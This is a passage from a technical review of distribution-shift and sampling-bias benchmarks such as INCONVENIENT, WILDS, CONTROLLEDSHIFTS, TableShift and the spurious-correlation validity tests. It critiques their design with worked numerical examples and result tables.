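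A third model, trained on a random sample of the same size as the biased one, would separate the two effects. The difference in performance between the models trained on the full pool and the random sample would show the effect of having fewer records, and the difference between those trained on the random and biased samples would show the effect of the bias. Without this third model, the conclusion's claim that performance fell "purely as a result of how the training sample was drawn" is too strong.

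### Which settings control the difficulty

The researchers tested three ways to make the benchmark harder. A smaller starting share increased the loss for every method. However, a smaller share also leaves fewer training records, so random samples would probably show the same trend.

The importance of the chosen feature, ranked by the strength of its correlation with the outcome, was a more informative control. Distorting a feature from the most important group lowered R² by 0.18 to 0.29 or AUC by 0.07 to 0.11. For the least important group, the drops were less than 0.07 in R² or 0.04 in AUC.

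The size of the requested change did not reliably control difficulty. In regression, larger amplification generally did more damage, but milder attenuation did not consistently do less damage. In classification, attenuation behaved more as expected, and amplification showed no consistent trend. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues suggest that changes to other coefficients cause this inconsistency.

The search order is another possible explanation, because the search starts from the most extreme sample and stops as soon as it meets the target. In the ten-record example, the first two records already give a slope of 3, so the search stops there for amplification factors of 1.15, 1.3, 1.5 and 2, and all four severity levels produce the same training set.

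A request for milder attenuation can produce a more harmful sample. If the slope must be below 0.6 in absolute value, a search using the reversal ranking rejects the first sample, with slope −1, and accepts the second, with slope −0.5. If the slope must be below 0.4, the search continues to six records, where the slope is 0. The R² is −0.42 with the 0.6 threshold and 0 with the 0.4 threshold. A designer could avoid this problem by choosing the sample whose coefficient is closest to the target and reporting the coefficient obtained.

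### Side effects on the other coefficients

The search aims at one feature but changes the coefficients of the rest. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues measured this by the relative change

‖β_biased − β_pool‖ / ‖β_pool‖

calculated over all the features that the search did not target. The double bars mean the length of the vector of coefficients, so 100% means that the overall change is as large as the original coefficients.

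| Operation | Regression, median change | Classification, median change |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 26% | 109% |
| Attenuation | 61% | 107% |
| Sign reversal | 55% | 104% |

The researchers take these changes as evidence that the benchmark creates a realistic shift across the whole dataset. Some spillover is inevitable, because the score ignores correlations between features. But coefficients fitted to a small sample also vary by chance, and logistic regression coefficients can become very large when a few records happen to separate the classes. A comparison with random samples of the same size would show how much of the 104% to 109% comes from selection.

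The side effects also prevent the benchmark from isolating the effect of changing one relationship, even though it controls that relationship's coefficient precisely. If a classifier fails after the search reverses the effect of age, the cause may be that reversal or the other changes in the data.

### Whether weighting could repair the sample

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues argue that no weighting of the biased records can restore a relationship that selection has removed, because selection depends on the outcome as well as the inputs. But known weights can correct for that dependence if every case has some chance of selection. The obstacle to full correction is the cut-off, which gives lower-scoring records no chance of selection.

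The seriousness of the obstacle depends on the cut-off. In the ten-record example, the four-record sample has outcomes of −1 and 0 at x = 1. No positive weights can raise their average to the population value of 1, so the claim is right. The six-record sample also includes the records (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and putting all the weight on these two restores the slope of 1. This recovers the relationship that selection had removed, though not the spread of outcomes in the population. However, the learner cannot tell from the sample which weights to use.

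Outside information can supply usable weights for some convenience samples. *A Note on Early Epidemiological Analysis of Coronavirus Disease 2019 Outbreak* (2020) describes reweighting crowdsourced records to resemble a formal sample design, which reduces bias and standard errors. INCONVENIENT provides no such information. Its designers could measure what weighting can achieve by selecting records with known probabilities, greater for high-scoring records and small but positive for low-scoring ones. A model trained using these probabilities would be a benchmark for methods that lack them.

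Some of the retained sets may involve little concept shift. In one group of binary tasks, CatBoost had an AUC of 1.000 after ordinary training and 0.879 after biased training. When the features determine the label almost completely, selection can hardly change P(Y | X), as in the noise-free Mechanical MNIST data. The drop in AUC in these tasks more likely comes from unfamiliar inputs and the smaller sample.

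The researchers also left out distributionally robust optimisation without group labels, which minimises the worst loss over a range of reweighted versions of the training data. They argue that tuning on biased validation data would favour the narrowest range, reducing the method to ERM. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Why artificial environments do not help

Invariance methods need at least two training environments, but INCONVENIENT provides a single sample. Splitting it at random doesn't help, because if the slope is −0.5 in the whole sample, it will be −0.5 in each half, apart from chance differences. A model trained with IRM or REx would therefore keep the reversed relationship, since it is stable across the two halves.

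Rezaeimanesh and colleagues go further and claim that the distortion is stable under any split. The four-record sample is a counterexample. If the two records that score 2 are in one environment and the two that score 1 are in the other, the slopes are −1 and 0. An invariance method could detect that the relationship varies, although neither slope equals the true slope of 1. But making this split requires the scores, which come from a model of the full pool.

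In Colored MNIST, neither training environment resembled the test environment, yet the difference between the two was enough for IRM to penalise colour. This contradicts the claim that invariance is informative only when some environment shows the population relationship. A collector with one convenience sample could therefore benefit from a second with a different bias, even if neither is representative.

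### Asking a language model which coefficients look wrong

INCONVENIENT is meant for methods that use knowledge from outside the sample. For example, a language model may have learned that high blood sugar is associated with a higher risk of diabetes, and may therefore treat a negative coefficient on blood sugar as suspicious.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested this ability by showing Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, the coefficients from 300 biased samples and asking it which looked most suspicious. They ranked the coefficients by how much each had changed. Recall@5 is the share of the five most-changed coefficients that are also among the five the model found most suspicious.

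| Operation | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| Amplification | 42.7% |
| Sign reversal | 36.7% |
| Attenuation | 32.7% |
| All | 37.4% |
| Random guessing | 16.8% |

On average, the model found about 1.9 of the five, compared with 0.8 by chance. It could have done this without any knowledge of the subject. Large coefficients tend to change by large amounts, so listing the five largest might also beat random guessing. That rule would be a better baseline, and partly following it would explain the model's higher score for amplification. A second check would be to show the model coefficients from unbiased samples. If it flagged the same features, it would be reacting to unusual features rather than to the distortion.

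Spotting a suspicious coefficient is also easier than correcting it. None of the seven methods in the main comparison can use feature names, so the benchmark has yet to show that a language model's knowledge improves predictions. One way to use such knowledge is to pull the fitted slope towards a value that the model considers plausible:

slope = (Σxy + λb) / (Σx² + λ)

Here b is the plausible value and λ is its weight, measured in records. In the four-record sample, Σxy = −2 and Σx² = 4. If b is 1 and λ is 4, the slope rises from −0.5 to (−2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.25. With 400 records in the same proportions, it would rise only to (−200 + 4)/(400 + 4) = −0.49. Standard ways of combining prior knowledge with data assume that a larger sample is more reliable. Under sampling bias, a method also has to allow for the chance that the whole sample is misleading.

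### Familiar datasets

A language model may also have been trained on the test data. The benchmark includes Boston and California house prices, Titanic passengers, German credit records and the Pima diabetes data, all common in online tutorials. A model could identify the distorted coefficient from a published analysis in its training data. That would not work for a new convenience sample, because nobody has published data on the population it came from. Datasets released after the model's training, or kept private, would make a fairer test.

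The 200 datasets include near-duplicates, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests. Ten of the 39 binary datasets have diabetes in their names, and wine quality appears nine times across the regression and multiclass lists. Averages over the collection therefore give some subjects much more weight than others. Several of the datasets, such as reviews of the ChatGPT app, were probably convenience samples to begin with.

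### Residuals and real recruitment

Real selection can produce similar distortions, although no recruiter ranks people by residual, which would require knowing everyone's outcome and fitting a model to the whole pool. Suppose 20% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers in a population have a disease. A clinic enrols all 100 local smokers. Of 100 non-smokers, it enrols all 10 who are ill but only 10 of the 90 who are healthy. In its records, 20% of smokers and 50% of non-smokers have the disease, so smoking appears protective.

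The clinic's sample misrepresents only the non-smokers, whereas a search using the reversal score would favour both unusually healthy smokers and unusually ill non-smokers. Everyone also has some chance of entering the clinic's sample, so a researcher who knew the selection rates could correct the bias.

Selection by residual also creates a visible pattern in numerical features. If a feature is centred on zero, records near the middle have scores close to zero, so a small sample excludes them. The remaining records lie mostly at the extremes, below the reference line on one side and above it on the other. A flexible model could learn this artificial jump, and a method could learn to detect the benchmark's search from it. Good results on INCONVENIENT would be more convincing if the same method also worked on samples biased by a plausible recruitment rule, such as the clinic's.

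## Using biases already present in collected data

Data from different hospitals, cameras and surveys already differ, so a benchmark designer can use these differences instead of creating a bias. In this changing-target design, the designer picks a variable, such as hospital, camera, region or year, then trains models on some of its values and tests them on others.

The split has to keep all data from the same source, such as a slide or hospital, together. Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, contains 455,954 small patches from only 50 slides. A random split would put patches from the same slide, with the same staining, in both the training and test sets, so a model could score well just by learning the look of individual slides. Holding out every patch from a hospital prevents this.

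Camelyon17 is one of the ten datasets in *Wilds*, which sets three requirements for each dataset. The split between training and test data must substantially lower the performance of a standard model, it must resemble a situation in which someone would use the model, and the training data must contain information that methods can learn from. The datasets meet the third requirement by including training data from several environments and labelling each record with its environment. Training a pedestrian detector on daytime photographs and testing it at night would fail the second requirement, because anyone building a real detector would collect photographs from both day and night.

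### Choosing the in-distribution comparison

A model may score low on a held-out region because the test cases there are harder, rather than because of the shift. In one *Wilds* task, a model learns to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and is tested on North American fields. Heads are harder to separate where the wheat grows densely, so a model could do worse in a densely planted region even if it had trained there. *Wilds* describes five comparisons that could help separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test cases.

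| Comparison | Trained on | Tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test environments | Test environments | Needs a large labelled training set from the test environments |
| Mixed-to-test | Both | Test environments | One model must fit both, so the score may be too low |
| Train-to-train | Training environments | Training environments | Ignores differences in difficulty |
| Random split | Shuffled data | Shuffled data | Ignores differences in difficulty |
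| Average | Usual training set | All groups, averaged | Ignores differences in difficulty |

The choice of baseline can considerably change the measured drop in performance. In FMoW, another *Wilds* dataset, a model classifies land use in satellite images. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards, and its score is its accuracy in the worst region. A standard model scored 57.4% on held-out images from the training years and about 32% on the later ones, an apparent drop of 25 points. But a model trained on a mixture of both periods scored only 48.6% on the later images. This suggests that the shift accounts for about 16 points of the drop, and that the rest, roughly a third, came from harder test images.

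The comparison can also show that a dataset is unsuitable. The *Wilds* team examined records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, with the task of predicting who had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the gaps. The team concluded that the shift had not caused the differences and left the dataset out.

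WILDS also left out a driving dataset and several splits of online reviews because performance barely fell on them. Its ten datasets therefore cannot show how often natural shifts reduce performance, and INCONVENIENT has the same limitation.

### Camelyon17, iWildCam and PovertyMap

Three of the datasets show how the split, the metric and the comparison fit together. The scores are for ERM.

| Dataset | Task | Held-out unit | Metric | In-distribution | OOD |
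|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect a tumour in a tissue patch | Hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam | Identify the species in a photograph | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| PovertyMap | Predict a wealth index from a satellite image | Country | Lower of two correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Camelyon17 uses three hospitals for training, a fourth for validation and a fifth for testing. *Wilds* cites earlier work suggesting that staining is the main difference between hospitals in similar datasets. The image patches are balanced between tumour and normal tissue, so a change in the tumour rate cannot explain the drop in accuracy at the test hospital.

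The in-distribution score comes from the training hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists 302,436 patches for training and 33,560 for in-distribution validation. The validation patches make up almost exactly a tenth of the total, which suggests that the designers drew individual patches at random rather than whole slides. If so, the in-distribution score measures performance on new patches from slides already seen in training, and the gap between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores includes the effect of new slides as well as a new hospital.

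iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals taken by motion-activated cameras, with 182 possible labels. The training set covers over 200 cameras, and the test photographs come from different ones. For each species, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's identifications that are right) with recall (the share of that species' photographs that the model finds). Macro F1 averages these scores so that a rare species counts as much as a common one. The designers divided the cameras at random, so the test cameras should be about as difficult as the training cameras, and a train-to-train comparison is reasonable.

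PovertyMap calculates the correlation between predicted wealth and wealth measured by household surveys, separately for urban and rural places, and reports the lower of the two. A model that could only distinguish towns from countryside might have a high overall correlation but would score badly here. The results are averages over five ways of dividing the countries, and the in-distribution score is from a mixed-to-test comparison.

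*Wilds* also tested three methods designed for shifted data. The table adds CivilComments, a toxic-comment detection task scored on the demographic group where a method performs worst.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

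The methods helped clearly only on CivilComments, where every group appears in the training data and a method can give the rare ones more weight. A method can't do this for an unseen hospital, as in Camelyon17. Results on Camelyon17 also varied widely. ERM had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs, so its 1.9-point lead over GroupDRO could easily be chance.

In 2026, the standard baseline on Camelyon17 still does worse on held-out hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* reports that the baseline, retrained from scratch, scores 96.6% on in-distribution validation but 78.7% and 67.3% on the two held-out hospitals, drops of about 18 and 29 points.

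Pretrained networks can do much better. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) used ERM to train a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and it scored 94.7% on Camelyon17. They also used a different architecture and different image augmentation, so pretraining may not account for the whole improvement.

Recent researchers disagree about whether to allow external pretraining. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) uses features from Phikon, a pretrained model, and states that its results are not a standard *Wilds* leaderboard entry. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) instead trains from scratch on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, so the network learns only from the benchmark's own images. A score on these datasets now means little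 unless the researchers report the pretraining data, because a model pretrained on many hospitals' slides may already have learned to cope with unfamiliar stains.

### Finding out-of-context cases in one dataset

A designer can also look for unusual cases within a single dataset. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, describe three steps:

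1. Find extra information about each record, such as labels for the other objects in a photograph.
2. Write a rule that uses this information to mark some records as out of context.
3. Test only on the marked records and, optionally, remove such records from training.

They applied this to COCO, using an extended set of labels that outlines background materials such as grass and sky as well as objects. The task is to say whether an object Y, such as a cow, is in the picture. Their first rule looks for another class C that tends to accompany Y and take up more space:

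A(C, Y) = E[area of C − area of Y | Y is present]

Area is a share of the image, and C counts as a context cue if A exceeds 0.05. For example, if grass covers 35% of the image on average in photographs of cows, and cows cover 15%, then A is 0.20 and grass is a cue for cows. A hard positive is an image that contains the object but in which every cue covers less than 10% of the image, such as a photograph of cows on pavement. A hard negative lacks the object but has a cue covering more than 10% of the image, such as a photograph of a dining table with plates and no bowl.

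The second rule uses the gist of the scene. Each COCO image has five captions, which a language model converts into vectors. Madras and Zemel averaged the vectors for each image and compared the result with the average for training images that contain the object. A photograph of a giraffe with cows in the background is a hard positive for cows under this rule, because its captions are unlike those of most cow pictures. It is not a hard positive under the first rule, because the cows are standing in a large field.

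The researchers kept the 12 objects for which the first rule's hard cases increased ERM's loss the most. For the methods that need groups, they divided the training images by whether the object and its strongest cue were present. The table gives AUC on hard cases, averaged over the 12 objects for the two natural benchmarks.

| Method | Waterbirds | Object cues | Gist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.691 | 0.865 | 0.826 |
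| Reweighting by label | 0.657 | 0.870 | 0.830 |
| Reweighting by group | 0.744 | 0.905 | 0.849 |
| IRM | 0.788 | 0.899 | 0.844 |
| GroupDRO | 0.929 | 0.911 | 0.849 |

GroupDRO's advantage over ERM is 0.238 on Waterbirds, 0.046 with object cues and 0.023 with gist. The advantage probably depends on how closely the training groups match the rule that selects the test cases. In Waterbirds they match exactly, because the background defines both. With object cues the groups cover only the strongest cue, and with gist they capture very little of what makes a scene unusual. A benchmark that gives methods the exact variable behind its hard cases will therefore overstate how well they would do with only an approximation of it.

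The hard cases are rare in the training data but not absent, so a method can give them more weight. If the designer also removes them from training, methods can no longer do this, and the task is different. The models that did better on hard cases tended to do worse on easy ones.

### Withholding one end of a range

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, re-split recordings of traffic to test models that predict where road users will move next. Their method separates two decisions. A characterisation function c turns each scenario s into a number or vector, and a splitting function f uses the result to assign the scenario to the seen or unseen set:

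s → c(s) → f(c(s)) = seen or unseen

Navarro and colleagues made three benchmarks from about 45,000 scenarios in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In each benchmark, models train and validate on seen scenarios and are tested on unseen ones, which make up roughly 15% of the scenarios.

| Benchmark | c measures | f withholds |
|---|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | Number of road users that do not affect the car | The highest 15% |
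| EgoSafeShift | Safety relevance, from the car's viewpoint | The highest 15% |
| Environments | Structure of the road map | The most distinct clusters of maps |

As a control, they also split the scenarios at random. The next table gives the change from seen validation scenarios to unseen test scenarios, averaged over five models. Final error is the distance between the true end point and the nearest of six predictions. The collision rate is the share of scenarios in which a predicted path passes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path.

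| Split | Final error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | −5.4% |

Final error alone would make EgoSafeShift look like the mildest of the three shifts, although it is the only one that increases collisions.

These gaps still mix the shift with the difficulty of the scenarios. Withholding the most safety-relevant scenarios leaves easier ones for validation. Navarro and colleagues also compute a stability score, which compares each model with a copy of itself trained on the random split. For one error measure, it is

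stability = √[(random seen error / shifted seen error) × (random unseen error / shifted unseen error)]

Wayformer, one of the five models, had final errors of 2.306 and 2.327 metres on the random split. On EgoSafeShift, its errors were 2.113 metres in seen scenarios and 2.356 metres in unseen ones. Dividing each random-split error by the matching EgoSafeShift error gives 1.091 and 0.988, so its stability on final error is √(1.091 × 0.988) = 1.04. This score is above 1 only because the seen scenarios were easier, so it does not show that the shift did no harm. A better control would take the model trained on the random split and test it on the same unseen scenarios, leaving out any that it had trained on.

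Navarro and colleagues argue that re-splitting one dataset varies only the chosen shift, but selecting on one property also changes any property related to it. They report that the BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift test sets overlap by 1% (shared scenarios divided by all scenarios in either set), and treat low overlap as evidence that the benchmarks test different conditions. Two unrelated selections of 15% would overlap by about 8%. An overlap of 1% means that only about 2% of the BackgroundAgents test scenarios are also in the top 15% for safety relevance, so the two properties are strongly related. BackgroundAgents also introduces another difference by deleting the irrelevant road users from its test scenarios but not from its training scenarios.

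### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A new hospital may use a stain that no training image has, or it may use a familiar stain on a different mix of tissue. Ye and colleagues defined a measure for each possibility. They assume that some features determine the label and that the others, z, such as stain or background, do not. With p for training probabilities and q for test probabilities, the definitions for a feature with separate values are:

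diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values of z that occur in only one of the two sets

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, over values of z that occur in both

Integrals replace the sums for continuous features, and both measures range from 0 to 1. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in about 85% of the pooled training images and 10% of the test images. If the two colours are equally common, each contributes 0.5 × (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75 to the second sum, so the correlation shift is ½ × 1.5 = 0.75. The diversity shift is zero because both colours occur in both sets. If the training and test hospitals have no stain in common, the diversity shift is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 and the correlation shift is zero.

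Usually nobody has a list of the features, so Ye and colleagues estimate them by training a network to tell training records from test records, using both the image and its label. They then estimate how the network's internal features are distributed in each set, and separate the feature values that occur in both sets from those that occur in only one. The definitions assume that both sets have the same share of each label and the same labelling rule. Reweighting can correct for different label shares, but the definitions do not cover hospitals that label ambiguous cases differently, as Mount Sinai did.

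Most datasets turned out to have mainly one kind of shift.

| Mainly diversity shift | Mainly correlation shift |
|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, cartoons and sketches) | Colored MNIST |
| OfficeHome (objects in different visual styles) | A modified version of CelebA |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | NICO (animals and vehicles in varied contexts) |
| Camelyon17 | |

The method also found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later collection that looks almost the same to people.

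Diversity shift and correlation shift do not correspond exactly to covariate shift and concept shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift and attributes correlation shift to hidden variables that affect both features and labels. Correlation shift can occur without concept shift, as in the version of Colored MNIST that selects images by colour and digit class.

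Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods. A method gained a point for each dataset on which it did clearly better than ERM and lost a point for each on which it did clearly worse. No method had a positive total on both the diversity datasets and the correlation datasets. RSC, which suppresses the features that a network relies on most, scored +2 on diversity and −1 on correlation, while REx scored −1 on diversity and +1 on correlation.

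REx's advantage in the second group came entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 56.3% and ERM scored 29.9%. The two methods scored almost the same on CelebA and NICO. The results support testing on both kinds of shift, but they are weak evidence that REx helps with correlation shift in collected photographs.

### Dividing a performance drop into parts

With tabular data, researchers can often estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind. Its software, WhyShift, uses a decomposition from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023).

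Cai and colleagues' example is a model that predicts whether someone is employed. Trained on census records from West Virginia, it was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. To find out why, one would like to compare the model's errors in the two states for people with the same characteristics. This is possible only for characteristics that are reasonably common in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution

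s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the distributions of characteristics in training and in use. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the model's average losses for people with characteristics x in each place. The increase in loss then has three parts:

increase = [E_S R_P − E_P R_P] + [E_S R_Q − E_S R_P] + [E_Q R_Q − E_S R_Q]

The subscript on E shows which distribution of characteristics to average over. The first and third parts measure covariate shift, because the mix of people changes while the relationship between characteristics and employment stays fixed. In the second part, the relationship changes and the mix does not, so it measures concept shift.

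The following invented figures match the two overall accuracies, with a single characteristic, rural or urban residence.

| Residence | Share, West Virginia | Share, Maryland | Error, West Virginia | Error, Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 80% | 20% | 29% | 35% |
| Urban | 20% | 80% | 34% | 40% |
| Overall | | | 30% | 39% |

The formula for s gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both groups, so the shared distribution is half rural and half urban. On that mix, the error is 31.5% with West Virginia's relationship and 37.5% with Maryland's.

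| Step | Change in error | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia's mix to the shared mix | 30% to 31.5% | Covariate |
| West Virginia's relationship to Maryland's | 31.5% to 37.5% | Concept |
| The shared mix to Maryland's mix | 37.5% to 39% | Covariate |

Concept shift accounts for 6 of the 9 points. Each part suggests a different remedy. If the first part is large, reweighting the West Virginia records to resemble Maryland may help. If the second is large, the designer needs new labelled data from Maryland or additional variables. If the third is large, the designer needs more records of people who are rare in West Virginia.

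When there are too many characteristics to tabulate every combination, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability π(x) that a record comes from the target data rather than the training data. If the two samples are the same size, weighting training records by π(x) and target records by 1 − π(x) gives both samples the shared mix of characteristics. Unlike ordinary importance weights, which can become extremely large, these weights never exceed 1 before rescaling.

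The division depends on which variables the dataset contains. Suppose rural residents of the two states differ in employment only because they work in different industries. This difference counts as covariate shift if the dataset includes a variable for industry, and as concept shift if it doesn't. So when a study finds that concept shift is common in tabular data, part of the reason may be that the tables omit important variables. The division is also specific to one trained model, and calculating it requires labelled cases from the target.

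### When the gap follows the label rate

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 yes-no prediction tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare. The gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance was strongly related to how much the label distribution changed.

A change in the label rate can create a performance gap even if the model recognises both classes as well as before. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones. If 10% of cases are positive, its accuracy is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%. If 40% are positive, its accuracy is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78%. Reporting the two rates separately, or reweighting the test cases to the original label rate, would show that the model had not become worse at recognising either class. However, a correlation across 15 tasks does not prove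 that label shift caused the gaps, because places with different label rates usually differ in other ways.

The TableShift result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that concept shift is common, because WhyShift would count at least part of the performance loss from a changed label rate as concept shift. To isolate the effect of the label rate, an evaluator can use Y instead of X in the decomposition, an option that Cai and colleagues mention.

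*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* found that methods designed for robustness could reduce the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but that they did so while lowering in-distribution accuracy. A model can have a small gap just because it was never very accurate, so a benchmark should report both accuracies as well as the gap.

### The price of realism

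Natural splits usually change several things at once. Moving to a new wildlife camera changes the lighting, the angle, the vegetation and the frequency of each species, so a drop in performance does not show which change caused it. The changes can also interact. In FMoW, accuracy differed between regions only when the test images also came from later years, so testing regions and years separately would not have revealed the difference.

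Often nobody recorded how cases entered the data. In the police records, the outcome is known only for people whom officers chose to stop, much as Heckman had wages only for women who worked. The designer therefore does not know the selection probabilities needed to correct the sample, and cannot set the bias magnitude or prevalence.

Having few environments limits the conclusions that a benchmark's results can support. If the 85,054 patches from Camelyon17's test hospital were independent, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 0.16 percentage points, yet the same model's accuracy differed by 11 percentage points between the two held-out hospitals. iWildCam has less of this problem because it has many more cameras than Camelyon17 has hospitals.

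The test set may also be unrepresentative. Balancing the tumour and normal patches in Camelyon17 makes accuracy easier to interpret, but a hospital's real slides are not balanced this way. The problem is harder to avoid in PovertyMap, because the model is meant to estimate wealth in countries that lack household surveys, yet only countries with surveys can appear in the test set. If surveys are less common in poorer or less stable countries, the test set leaves out many of the places where people would rely on the model most.

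## Checking that the benchmark measures what it claims

A low score on a shifted test set can have causes other than a spurious feature. Two benchmarks meant to measure robustness to spurious features can also rank the same methods very differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies from SubpopBench, a software library that covers 22 training methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and water. Scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and even those on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

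### Three tests of validity

To decide which benchmarks to trust, Bell and colleagues proposed three tests:

1. ERM failure. Ordinary training must do worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
2. Discriminative power. Different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
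3. Convergent validity. The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The third test needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much harder the spurious feature makes the task, and measure this with a statistic called K:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | images, reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | images, ERM model) ]

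Both models have the same architecture. The reweighted one is trained with each example weighted by N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land has a weight of about 86, and each landbird on land has a weight of about 1.4. A high K means that penalising the model for using the background greatly improves its predictions for the worst group.

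The published values of K are small, so they are presumably averages per image. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32, so the reweighted model typically gives the correct label e^1.32, or 3.7, times the probability that ERM does, for example 75% instead of 20%.

K reflects both how often labels and features occur together and how easily a model can learn each of them, whereas bias magnitude depends only on how often they occur together. Bell and colleagues added noise to Waterbirds images without changing the counts in each group. K fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, because the background became less useful, and rose when they added it to the birds.

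### How the benchmarks did

To get the convergent validity figure, the researchers calculated the correlation between the methods' scores for each pair of benchmarks, then fitted a line to measure how fast this correlation fell as the difference in K grew. A figure of 0.41 means that the correlation fell by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | K | ERM's spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
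|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues built two of these benchmarks to check their own tests. Citybirds copies Waterbirds but uses urban and rural backgrounds, and has the same K. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, and models recognise the region too poorly for it to serve as a shortcut. The researchers still count it as passing the first two tests, so those two alone cannot establish that a benchmark measures reliance on a spurious feature. They set no numerical cut-offs, and the spread across methods that they accept for Animals vs. Plants (2.96) is not much larger than the one they reject for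 ImageNetBG (2.16).

ImageNetBG, which was designed to measure whether models rely on image backgrounds, failed all three tests. This result is weak evidence about the images themselves, because SubpopBench has no background labels for them and uses the classes as groups instead. A model could rely heavily on backgrounds without performing much worse on any one class than on the others.

MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, failed only on convergent validity, and the evidence for that failure is weak. Bell and colleagues calculated K with an image network for the image benchmarks and with BERT, a language model, for the text benchmarks, and they warn that the two sets of K values are not comparable. MultiNLI can therefore be properly compared only with CivilComments, but its convergent validity figure seems to include the image benchmarks too.

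A benchmark can also pass the first two tests at one training size and nearly fail them at another. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports OOD accuracy on a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69.0% and a network trained on greyscale images scored 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0% and 93.0%. The gap between ERM and the better of two robust methods shrank from 5.5 points to 1.5.

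### Waterbirds against NICO++

NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so its reweighted model did worse than ERM on the worst group. If K measures what matters, spurious features contribute little to the difficulty of NICO++, and its disagreement with Waterbirds is what the third test predicts. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) presented NICO++ as a benchmark for generalising to new domains, which supports this reading.

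In the published results, mean worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the standard deviation across methods was about 6 points on both. Bell and colleagues therefore rule out the possibility that all methods score about the same on one of the benchmarks.

However, the spread on NICO++ could be largely chance. Bell and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% for three methods. These equal 15, 16 and 17 out of 45, as they would if each were the average of three training runs tested on a worst group of 15 images. If the group is that small, one more correctly classified image in one run separates each method from the next. Benchmark designers should therefore report the size of the smallest test group and calculate how much the ranking would vary with a different sample of test images.

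### Picking the benchmark nearest to a real problem

Bell and colleagues recommend that someone with a new dataset calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They compared this with choosing the method that had the highest average over all benchmarks (GroupDRO) or over the valid ones only (ReSample, which samples equally from each group). The table gives the worst-group accuracy of each choice.

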